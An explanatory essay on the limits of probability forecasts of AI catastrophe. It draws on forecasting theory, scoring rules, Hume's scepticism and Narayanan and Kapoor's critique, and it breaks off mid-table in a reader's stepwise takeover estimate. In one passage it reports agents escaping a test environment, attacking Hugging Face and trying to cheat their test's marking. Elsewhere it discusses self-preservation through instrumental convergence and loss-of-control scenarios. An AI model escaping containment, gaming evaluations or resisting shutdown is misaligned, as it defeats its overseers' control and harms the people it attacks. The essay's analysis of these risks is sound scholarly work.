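# Limits of confident forecasts about remote AI catastrophe

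## What is disputed, and what a probability forecast claims

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of civilisation caused by artificial intelligence (AI). None has happened, but researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish probabilities for one, often called "p(doom)", and their numbers differ very widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who regards it as effectively zero. After months of argument in a 2022 forecasting tournament, even participants well inside the extremes still differed by a factor of a hundred, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some people refuse to give a number. Demis Hassabis,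 the head of Google DeepMind, has said it is "nonsense to put a probability on it" while insisting that the risk is not zero, as *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis* reports.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert prediction for decades, requires a forecast to have a measurable outcome and a deadline, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) applies this rule to the AI debate. Public estimates often fail to meet it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that puts the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. It also attributes to Marcus Williams of OpenAI a figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger,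 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said more than 10% within the next decade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", an outcome that could occur without anyone dying.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 70% if governments do nothing and 10% if they regulate, and thinks regulation is 60% likely. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. Two forecasters who share all these views could still publish different numbers, if one gives the 70% for no regulation and the other gives the overall 34%. Deadlines can also change when a forecast is repeated. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a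 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade" in the article itself but "this decade" in the summary above it, which shortens the period by more than half.

Some of the numbers may not be forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20% over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the figure is not based on science or research. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. But NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton also told the BBC it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk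 as low as 1%. That is a claim about the size of the risk, so it needs justification.

### Three ways to be remote

An outcome can be remote from present experience because it is far in the future, because it is unlike anything anyone has observed, or because it can be predicted only through a long series of inferences. These three kinds of remoteness make a forecast less reliable to different degrees.

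Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse in the year 2200 with great confidence, because they know the motions of the Earth and the Moon and have checked their theory against centuries of eclipses. Small irregularities in the Earth's rotation make it harder to say exactly where the shadow will fall, but they add little doubt that the eclipse will happen. So distance in time does not by itself make a forecast unreliable, but it does weaken one that depends on what people do in the meantime, because inventions, laws and habits change far more than orbits do.

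A baker with twenty years of sales records knows roughly how many loaves she will sell next Saturday. If the only bridge into town closes on Friday for the first time, her records become a less reliable basis for that forecast, even though Saturday is no further away, because they all come from when the bridge was open.

The standard example of a long chain of inference going wrong is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, Silver split the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked. If the first stage stays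 at 50% and each later one rises to 80%, his chance comes to 16%, ten times higher. Splitting a forecast into steps is still sensible, because events that need many things to happen are less likely, but a modest error repeated at every step becomes a large one.

AI catastrophe is unlike past cases, and forecasting it depends on a chain of inference. Distance in time is hardly the main problem for Williams, whose horizon is three years, or Hubinger, whose horizon is ten.

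### The argument as a chain

The most common form of the argument has four steps: developers build AI systems far more capable than today's, some of these systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, people fail to correct them, and the resulting harm is irreversible. Disaster could also come about in other ways, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) treats loss of control as one of four possible primary causes. But the speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a conference talk on estimating the risk, thought that very high probabilities come mainly from the scenario in which bad AI agents gain control of the future.

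Evidence on capability is the easiest to collect, because researchers can test systems on set problems and observe what happens when people use them in real jobs. Interpreting the results is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a system's exam scores do not even establish whether it can replace a worker, so test scores can rise quickly while the first link remains unsettled.

The evidence on unintended aims comes from observing how systems behave under test and in use. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test was marked and to cheat it, according to an outside investigation summarised by the Czech site Smartmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This is good evidence that systems can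 take harmful steps nobody asked for while pursuing a goal somebody set, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would hold lasting aims against its makers' wishes. To support the latter claim, proponents add theory, notably "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will tend towards common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

Whether people fail to correct an AI system depends on institutions as well as engineering. The relevant evidence includes trials of shutdown and containment, how quickly people notice real incidents, and how much authority firms and governments have already delegated to AI. Human response is hard to quantify even when the physical hazard is well understood. For example, titotal observes that scientists can estimate how often a large asteroid hits the Earth but have no reliable empirical way to estimate humanity's chance of deflecting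 one.

People disagree sharply about these middle links. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their views formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected future systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the size of each camp in the wider profession is uncertain. The clustering is more useful because it suggests that people judge the links together, based on a general picture of what AI is, rather than weighing each on its own evidence.

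Irreversibility has the least evidence. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. A disaster that people recover from is not an example of this, and observing one that they do not recover from would come too late to be useful. Indirect evidence is available from how societies recovered from wars and epidemics, how far food and power supplies depend on computers that an attacker could disable, and whether a system could keep copies of itself running after its owners tried to stop it.

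### Frequencies, beliefs and scores

Some probabilities are based on observed frequencies. If 1,000 of the 20,000 insured drivers in a city had an accident last year, an insurer can give a driver from that city a 5% chance of having one this year. The 20,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the insurer compares the new one. The base rate is the share of that class in which the outcome occurred, here 5%. The records do not determine which class to use. For a 22-year-old driver, the insurer could instead use the city's 2,000 insured drivers under 25. If 120 of them had accidents, the base rate would be 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who use car insurance as their example, suggest that such estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate.

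Ignoring a base rate, where one exists, can make a forecast badly wrong. Titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Knowing little about an event is a poor reason to think it fairly likely. For AI catastrophe, though, there is no record comparable to the geological one to consult.

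A subjective probability expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not it is based on an observed frequency. Choices between bets can give it a concrete meaning. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 10% should be indifferent between receiving a prize if it rains and receiving the same prize if she draws the one red ball from a bag of ten. This test fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the prize. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers are hunches expressed as percentages, unlike the odds of a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data. Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when someone with Hubinger's job says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record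 of predicting such events. Both complaints are fair about what listeners infer, but neither shows that a person cannot hold a considered degree of belief.

A worse problem is that the belief may change with how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked members of the public for the chance of AI extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it first gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to fill in a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong. Titotal, who reports the result, attributes the difference to anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers a person has just seen or has in mind.

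Forecasters can check their beliefs against events when a question resolves. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, such as 20 times out of 200. She can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 21 days out of 70, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the days when rain is more likely. A better forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts help people decide when to take an umbrella.

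Scoring rules capture the difference. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. The unvarying forecaster scores 0.21 and her rival 0.11. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln *p* if the event occurs, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Here higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

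| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.0101 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |

If a rare event happens, logarithmic scoring gives the 0.01% forecaster a much worse result than the 1% forecaster, and gives a forecaster who said 0% minus infinity, while Brier scoring gives all three nearly the same result. If the event doesn't happen, as is usual, both rules give the 1% and 0.01% forecasters nearly the same result, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

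Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. But this applies only if she has a single number in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor object that on AI risk people more often have a wide range, and that a proper rule then rewards them for reporting its mean. A person who gives equal weight to 0.1%, 1% and 10% would report 3.7%, although her middle value is 1%.

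### Where the positions part

On the restrictive view, probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify belief or policy. The oldest source of this view is David Hume's rule that enquiry should keep to what experience can reach. On the continuity view, forecasters can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe with the methods they use for other rare disasters, but with a wider margin of error. On the imprecise view, the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, or none, and people must decide without a precise probability.

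They disagree about three questions. Can anyone extend a trend in AI beyond the range of the data, and if so, how far? Does skill at forecasting events a few months or years away carry over to events decades away, or to forecasts that nobody could score? Can anything people observe now count as evidence for or against a claim about a disaster that has not happened? Someone who answers no to all three has little basis for giving a probability. Even a qualified yes to any of them may leave a range too wide to settle what governments should do.

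## Hume's rule for limiting enquiry

In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, near the end of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume complains that the human imagination is drawn to whatever is remote and extraordinary, and turns to the most distant parts of space and time to escape familiar things. He thinks a correct judgment avoids "all distant and high enquiries" and keeps to common life and daily experience, leaving the grander topics to poets, orators, priests and politicians. The restrictive view is based on this rule, though Hume had mostly religious and cosmological topics in mind, such as how the world began.

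Hume reaches the rule through a more extreme position, Pyrrhonism. The Pyrrhonians, named after the ancient Greek sceptic Pyrrho, doubted everything, including whether fire will burn the next time someone lights it. Hume thinks their arguments are very hard to refute but impossible to live by. People who held to them would stop talking and acting and would eventually starve, though he sees little danger of this, because the first trivial event of the day dispels such doubts. But he thinks a little Pyrrhonism is useful, because it makes people more modest in all their reasoning and persuades them to restrict the subjects they reason about.

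The restriction still allows philosophy, which Hume describes as "the reflections of common life, methodized and corrected". He objects to going beyond common life with faculties that he considers weak and inaccurate even within it. He writes that even after a thousand trials, nobody can give a satisfactory reason for believing that a stone will fall, and he asks how anyone could then be satisfied with a conclusion about the origin of worlds, or about the state of nature "from, and to eternity". Because "to eternity" includes the future, the rule covers forecasts.

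### From causes to custom

The remark about the stone depends on Hume's account of cause and effect. Millican, in his *Introduction* (2007) to the Oxford edition of the *Enquiry*, explains it with one of Hume's favourite examples, a billiard ball rolling towards another. An observer expects the second ball to move. She can't see this in advance, and she can't prove it by logic, because she can easily imagine the second ball staying still. She expects it to move because she has seen similar collisions before and assumes future ones will resemble them.

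Hume concludes that people infer the future from the past out of custom, a habit of mind that grows with repeated experience. Logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, since there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course. The senses show one event following another, but not the powers that might connect them. Past experience cannot establish the resemblance either, because anyone who argues that it will continue since it has held so far is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

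The account applies to every belief about things that a person is neither perceiving nor remembering, including every forecast. It also means that nobody can discover causes by thought alone. Hume writes that, for all pure reasoning can show, a falling pebble might put out the sun. By the same argument, pure reasoning cannot show whether a very capable AI system would destroy humanity. Hume also gives no support to those who dismiss AI catastrophe because it sounds absurd. Millican observes that relativity and quantum mechanics later forced scientists to accept, often reluctantly, that a theory can be true even if human reason finds it unintelligible.

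If nobody can justify even the inference about the stone, the rule needs some other basis for trusting it more than inferences about the origin of worlds. That basis has to be custom. People have seen a great many stones fall and have come to expect it, but nobody has seen a series of worlds begin. It is less clear whether a habit can make a belief reasonable as well as irresistible. Some of Hume's remarks suggest an irrationalist, for whom any inference that feels natural is as legitimate as any other. Millican rejects that reading. He argues that Hume adopts custom as his standard for judging inferences, and uses it to defend disciplined science and condemn superstition and traditional metaphysics. The rule depends on something like Millican's reading, because an irrationalist could report that he found cosmology unconvincing but would have no grounds for criticising people who were convinced.

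### The building and the footprint

One section earlier in the *Enquiry*, in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, Hume recounts a conversation with a friend who makes a speech in the character of the Greek philosopher Epicurus. The opponents in the speech first infer from the order of nature that a wise and good god designed it. They then infer from his wisdom and goodness that he will one day reward virtue and punish vice more fully than he does now. Their argument ends in a forecast of a remote event, and the forecast depends on a cause that nobody has observed directly.

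The friend accepts the inference to a designer for the sake of argument and attacks the forecast of a better world to come. He says that when we infer a cause from its effect, we can credit the cause only with what is needed to produce that effect. If a ten-ounce body rises on one side of a pair of scales, the weight on the other side must be more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it is more than a hundred. Someone who sees a picture by the Greek painter Zeuxis can conclude that he painted well, but not that he was also a sculptor or an architect. In the same way, people who know a god only through the world can credit him with only as much goodness as the world displays. They cannot then infer that a better world will come, because that inference relies on extra goodness they added themselves.

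The scales show only that the weight is over ten ounces. They give us no reason to think that it is over a hundred, but that is not a reason to think that it is under a hundred. With other knowledge, we can say how likely each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scales belong to a grocer who owns 20 weights. Sixteen are heavier than ten ounces, and 4 of those 16 are heavier than a hundred. If she thinks her assistant picked one at random, the chance that it is over a hundred ounces is 4 in 16, or 25%. She could not get that figure from the scales alone, because it depends on what she knows about the other weights.

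Hume, speaking for himself, raises an objection. Someone who comes across a half-finished building, surrounded by brick, mortar and masons' tools, infers that people are building it and will soon finish it. Someone who finds a single human footprint on a beach infers that a man walked past and left a second print, which the sea has washed away. Both reason from an effect to its cause, and then from that cause to other effects that nobody has seen. Hume asks why we can't reason the same way about the present world, treating it as an unfinished building.

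The friend replies that these inferences draw on a great deal of other experience. People know builders' motives and habits, and they know that men have two feet. Without that background, the footprint would prove only that something of the same shape had made it. The god in the argument is different, because the world is the only evidence of him and he belongs to no species that anyone has studied.

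The friend also explains why people make the bad inference. They silently put themselves in the god's place and assume that he will do what they would do. Human plans and inclinations are connected in ways that people learn from experience, so knowing one of a person's intentions often helps predict the next. That reasoning fails, the friend argues, for a being "so different, and so much superior", who has less in common with anything else in the universe than the sun has with a candle. What people imagine to be a perfection in such a being might really be a defect.

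Hume closes by doubting the friend's assumption that people could know a cause from a single effect alone. People can infer one thing from another only after finding things of those two kinds constantly together, so an entirely singular effect would support no conjecture about its cause. That would invalidate the inference to a designer as well as the forecast. If the same holds for entirely singular causes, there would be no basis for forecasting their effects, even with a very wide range of probabilities.

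### Philo and Cleanthes

In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death, Hume divides the dispute between characters. Philo is a sceptic, and Cleanthes believes that the order of nature proves a designer. Since Hume speaks through both of them, no single speech settles what he himself thought.

In Part 1 Philo restates the rule and gives a practical reason for it. When people reason about trade, morals or politics, they can keep checking their conclusions against common sense and experience. They lose this check when they turn to "the two eternities, before and after the present state of things", and become like foreigners who may unknowingly break a local law at any moment. In daily life, everyday evidence outweighs sceptical arguments, but on remote subjects those arguments are as strong as the ones opposing them, and the mind stays in suspense.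 Philo therefore advises suspending judgment about remote questions, which is different from believing that a remote event is unlikely.

Cleanthes answers that Philo does not follow this advice in science. It would be ridiculous, he says, to reject Newton's minute analysis of the rays that form a rainbow on the grounds that light is too refined a subject for humans. It would be just as ridiculous to have no particular objection to Copernicus and Galileo's arguments that the Earth moves, yet withhold assent because the heavens are too remote. Cleanthes adds that philosophers worked out the true system of the planets while the way food nourishes the body was still a mystery, so closeness to daily life was a poor guide to what people could know. He says even sceptics weigh each piece of scientific evidence on its own and believe in proportion to it, and he attributes their different treatment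 of religion to prejudice.

In Part 2, Philo responds by accepting Copernican astronomy and explaining how experience supports it. Cleanthes has suggested that a quibbler could ask the Copernicans whether they have seen other earths that move. Philo interrupts to say that "we have other earths", citing the Moon and Venus, which turn, and the satellites that circle Jupiter and Saturn. He credits Galileo with turning the planets into objects of experience by showing, point by point, how closely the Moon resembles the Earth. Millican notes that Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth orbits the Sun, but that astronomers lacked the evidence to challenge the older system decisively until after Galileo built a telescope in 1609–10. Galileo saw mountains and craters on the Moon, four moons orbiting Jupiter, and phases of Venus that the older system could not account for.

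Philo then asks Cleanthes whether worlds have ever formed under his eye. Astronomers have come closer to seeing this since Hume's time, by photographing discs of gas and dust around young stars in which planets appear to be forming. But Philo meant the universe as a whole, and nobody has watched another universe begin.

In Part 3, Cleanthes gives another example, which is a problem for arguments from singularity. He imagines a voice from the clouds, louder and more melodious than any human voice, that speaks to every nation at the same instant, each in its own language, and gives wise instruction. Nobody has experience of such a voice or of anything that could produce it, but no listener would attribute it to the whistling of the wind. According to the narrator, Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded", and a third character saved him by interrupting. The example works because the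 voice resembles ordinary speech in the respects that matter for inferring a mind, even though its loudness and reach have no precedent. Anyone who objects to a forecast because the event is unique therefore also has to show that the event differs from known cases in the respects on which the forecast depends.

### Three readings, tested on astronomy

People who appeal to Hume's rule may mean that certain subjects are off limits, that any conclusion about a remote subject needs links to things people have observed, or only that confidence should shrink as the evidence gets thinner. Astronomy is a good test of these readings because Hume accepts it, listing it with history, chronology and geography among the studies that reason about particular facts.

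Reading Hume's rule as a ban on certain subjects is closest to his wording, since he writes of limiting enquiry "to such subjects as are best adapted" to human understanding. But a ban on remote subjects would wrongly exclude astronomy, because someone who calculates an eclipse centuries ahead is reasoning about a remote time and place. A defender could reply that Hume meant to exclude only theology and the beginning and end of the universe. Yet Hume allows that even theology "has a foundation in reason, so far as it is supported by experience". If experience can readmit a banned subject, a forecaster needs to examine the relevant experience, because the subject alone doesn't determine whether enquiry is justified.

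A rule that requires links to experience admits astronomy, for the reason Philo gives. It also explains why Hume's friend accepts the inference from the footprint but rejects the inference to a god. The rule agrees with the test at the end of the *Enquiry*, where Hume would burn any book that contains neither abstract reasoning about quantity or number nor experimental reasoning about matters of fact. His distinction between the two kinds of reasoning is useful for disaster forecasts. A calculation that multiplies the probabilities of four steps contains sound reasoning about number, but arithmetic cannot establish whether those probabilities are right, because that is a question of fact.

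Hume never says how close a link has to be, which is a problem for this reading. In the *Dialogues*, Philo treats closeness as a matter of degree. Once we have found that blood circulates in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in others. Finding it in frogs and fishes gives a strong presumption that it happens in humans too. The inference from animals to the circulation of sap in plants is much weaker, and Philo reports that people who hastily drew it turned out to be mistaken. He offers no rule for telling in advance when an analogy is too weak to use. Modern critics of AI probabilities raise the same difficulty about reference classes.

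Hume's rule for limiting enquiry asks for more than proportioned confidence, although that demand alone would avoid drawing any line between subjects. Millican finds the principle of proportion in several parts of the *Enquiry*. In the section on miracles, Hume writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and in the section on animals the strength of an inference depends on the degree of resemblance. The principle easily allows astronomy, since an astronomer can be almost certain about next year's eclipses and much less sure whether other planets have inhabitants who think, which is one of Philo's examples. But it would not limit enquiry, because nobody would have to avoid distant questions as long as she held her answers tentatively. Hume also gives the two pieces of advice separately. He first recommends doubt and modesty in every kind of reasoning, and only then introduces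 the limit on subjects as "another species of mitigated scepticism". He would have had no need to mention the limit if it were just more modesty.

The demand for links fits Hume's texts best, with proportioned confidence governing the conclusions people draw once they have found some links. A ban on subjects, the reading that fits astronomy worst, would rule out AI forecasts before anyone looked at the evidence. A demand for links requires people to check what experience supports each step of the argument for catastrophe. Proportioned confidence alone would allow almost any forecast, provided the forecaster was unsure enough about it.

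### Hume and AI doom

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. One entrant, a self-described student of Hume, argued from two premises. The first is that all knowledge comes from impressions of the external world, so reasoning about cause and effect is weak where experience is limited. The second is that societies develop rather like organisms, in circumstances too complex for anyone living through them to understand, and that their future is unknowable.

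On the first premise, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect. People are almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow because they have seen it rise so often, but they have no such experience of superintelligence. The entrant mainly objected to people who become convinced of startling conclusions by thinking an argument over for a long time. The example was Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who had said in an interview that he came to believe in very rapid AI progress partly by sitting with the arguments for a few years. This is a little harsh on Davidson, because in the same answer he also appealed to seventy years of computing and a decade of heavy investment in training AI, and he lists the neglect of evidence about current progress as a weakness of his own report on AI timelines.

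An example supporting the second premise is that no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor. Davidson had used similar examples to draw a different lesson, that speculative claims about the future deserve consideration because people in the past had no idea how radically the world would change. The two lessons are compatible because a poor record of long-range prediction counts equally against confident forecasts of catastrophe and confident forecasts that the next hundred years will be ordinary.

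The entrant concluded only that readers should widen their error bars and rely more on experiments than on armchair argument. In the essay, the entrant conceded that the empirical case for AI risk might be compelling and added that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In later discussion the entrant went further and doubted that anyone yet has the evidence to assign a meaningful probability to AI killing everyone.

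A commenter replied that the premises are too vague to exclude anything. Of course people need some information about the world to form accurate beliefs, but a useful premise would have to specify how much experience a forecast needs, and of what kind, and the entrant never did. If the claim is that forecasts of AI catastrophe draw on no experience, the commenter thought it plainly untrue. The historical premise has a similar defect. In its weak form it denies only that seers can foresee the distant future, which nobody disputes. The strong form implies that people cannot tell which of their possible actions are good, and the commenter offered the war against Nazi Germany as a counterexample.

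Most of this is fair. The missing standard is the one Hume also leaves out when Philo moves from frogs to plants. But the premises still count against a forecast whose only support is that its author has thought about an argument for years and found no flaw in it.

The commenter also argued that the call for humility counts against very low estimates, because admitting more uncertainty can easily raise them. A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might later arrive at, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify putting the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Her probability today must then be at least 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%, even if she is sure that in every other case she will end up seeing no risk at all. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% must therefore think the chance of a justified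 5% is at most 2%, which takes a lot of confidence on a question this new.

Someone else in the discussion concluded that developers should build stronger AI to get the missing evidence. That is sensible for most technologies, where people learn from failures, but it is poor advice when nobody could undo the failure.

The entrant also used Hume to argue that the danger is smaller than many people think. If all knowledge depends on observation, even a superintelligent system could not devise a devastating weapon by thought alone. It would need experiments and good data, which take time. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about systems that nobody has observed, and the entrant derived it from a general theory of knowledge, which is the kind of reasoning the essay warns against. People would have to learn from experience how much the need for experiments would slow such a system down.

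Appeals to experience can mislead in the other direction too. Eliezer Yudkowsky satirises them in a dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, tells people to ignore abstract theories and look at the record, in which everyone who invested has got back 144% of their money two years later. An epistemologist objects that this still involves an assumption. Hume would have agreed, because past payments support a forecast of further payments only if the future resembles the past. We can recognise the scheme as a fraud from wider experience of how such schemes have ended, which plays the same role here as knowing that people have two feet. The argument that AI will never cause a catastrophe because it never has takes the same form as the spokesman's and is no more Humean.

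### Is AI more like the building or the god?

The answer to this question largely determines what Hume's rule implies for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Hume could not have asked the question, and the contest entrant did not ask it.

AI resembles the building in several ways. People make it, and they announce what they intend to make next. Researchers have studied a long series of earlier systems, so a new one belongs to a familiar kind. Much of the subject also falls under trade and politics, where Philo thinks experience can keep reasoning in check. Just as a passer-by who sees a building site expects the walls to go up, someone who sees companies raising money, buying chips and training larger models can expect more capable systems, which is the first step in the argument for catastrophe. She may still be wrong, for example if the companies run out of money.

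The resemblance weakens at the next step, where AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend. Hume's passer-by can predict a finished house because he knows what builders want. Here the worry is that the system will depart from its builders' wishes, so knowing them is little help. A better comparison would be a surveyor who predicts that a building will crack, having seen many buildings fail and knowing about subsidence and bad mortar. The corresponding experience with AI is of systems that misbehave, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. By the standard of the ten-ounce weight, that incident gives no reason to think that such agents would try to take over a country, or to rule it out.

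The friend's warning about superior beings applies to systems far more capable than people. It counts against the argument that a superintelligence would seize power because a clever and ambitious person in its position would, and equally against the reassuring argument that a superior mind would be wise enough to be kind. Both arguments attribute human motives to something that may not share them. Instrumental convergence is meant to avoid this mistake by appealing to what is useful for almost any goal. For example, a system cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off, whatever the task is. But people can find out whether real systems will act on that consideration only by observing how they behave.

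Forecasters have one large advantage over Hume's theologians, who knew the world's maker only by a single effect, the world itself. Researchers can run an AI system thousands of times, vary its instructions, compare it with earlier versions and examine its internal workings. Today's language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, so some likeness to human motives would not be surprising, and researchers can test for it.

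However, all of these observations are of existing systems, and the forecast is about later ones. In the *Dialogues*, Philo warns that a change in size, situation or arrangement can have the most unexpected consequences, and that only new experiments can prove that the change makes no difference. A system that could escape correction would differ from today's in both size and situation. Hume's rule does not settle how far a trend in today's systems can support a forecast about one that differs in these ways.

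Past disasters offer some experience relevant to the last two steps, failed correction and irreversible harm. Many other parts of the outcome also resemble things people have seen, but there is no example of a whole civilisation losing control to something it had built. Cleanthes would ask for the evidence on each part. Philo would probably suspend judgment about the whole, but he admits that a sceptic "must act" and live like everyone else, so a government that shared his doubts would still have to decide what to do.

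## The case that no probability of AI catastrophe can be justified

Under Hume's rule, each step of a forecast needs support from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar test to estimates of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They conclude that the existing numbers have too little support for governments to use. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence about AI, as everyone would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the same complaint about the coverage of Hubinger's estimate in September 2026, saying that hardly anyone asked where the figure came from because people assumed that those who build AI must know best.

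Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no current estimate of the probability of AI extinction can justify public policy. They accept that a unique event can have a probability and that better evidence might one day support a number. They also don't object to forecasts of AI extinction as academic work or as a help to private companies. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: counting similar past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or relying on the forecaster's judgment.

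### No good reference class, no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor rank forecasts by how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses have the closest matches, and car accidents have slightly looser ones. Political events are harder to forecast this way. In 2015, for example, people wanted to know whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Each of these classes might give a different base rate, and the forecaster has to choose between them by intuition.

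Human extinction caused by AI is much further along the scale. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

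They concede that this is a difference of degree, not of kind. A poor reference class therefore supports a poor estimate rather than no estimate, and they don't say how poor the class must be before it supports none. They could answer that this depends on how the estimate will be used. An insurer can tolerate an error of 20%, but a government deciding whether to restrict an industry needs at least to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.001%, and it can't learn that from the extinction of the dodo.

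A manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that people already reason about dangers with no clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and the nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting their use today to forecasting a modern American presidential election from the results of those held before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, because a forecaster can ask how much the danger would rise if, for example, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. That is a good reason to attempt a forecast but a weaker reason to trust the final figure, since someone can be right that an event would double a risk while being badly wrong about the risk itself.

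A theory can sometimes replace past cases as the basis for a probability. A poker player with four hearts and one card to come can see six cards, which leaves 46 unseen. Nine of those are hearts, so her chance of completing the flush is 9 in 46, or about 20%, even if she has never played before. Astronomers can similarly use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. For AI, researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain and estimating how many computations a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and even knowing the exact computing power needed would not show whether people could control the system. Instrumental convergence addresses control, but it predicts a tendency without giving its probability.

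### What judgment can add

Most published figures therefore come from judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs past cases or a theory, even though she doesn't have to explain how she used them. When they read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might wipe out humanity by accident while trying to cool the planet so that computers run faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sensibly advises forecasters to allow for the chance that their whole analysis is mistaken, but they can only guess how large that chance is, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong.

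A reader's comment on the essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor write, shows how this happens. The reader split AI takeover into five steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had occurred:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds human-level AI | 95% |
| Powerful agents arrive before controlling them becomes easy | 65% |
| Some of these agents have harmful aims | 20% |
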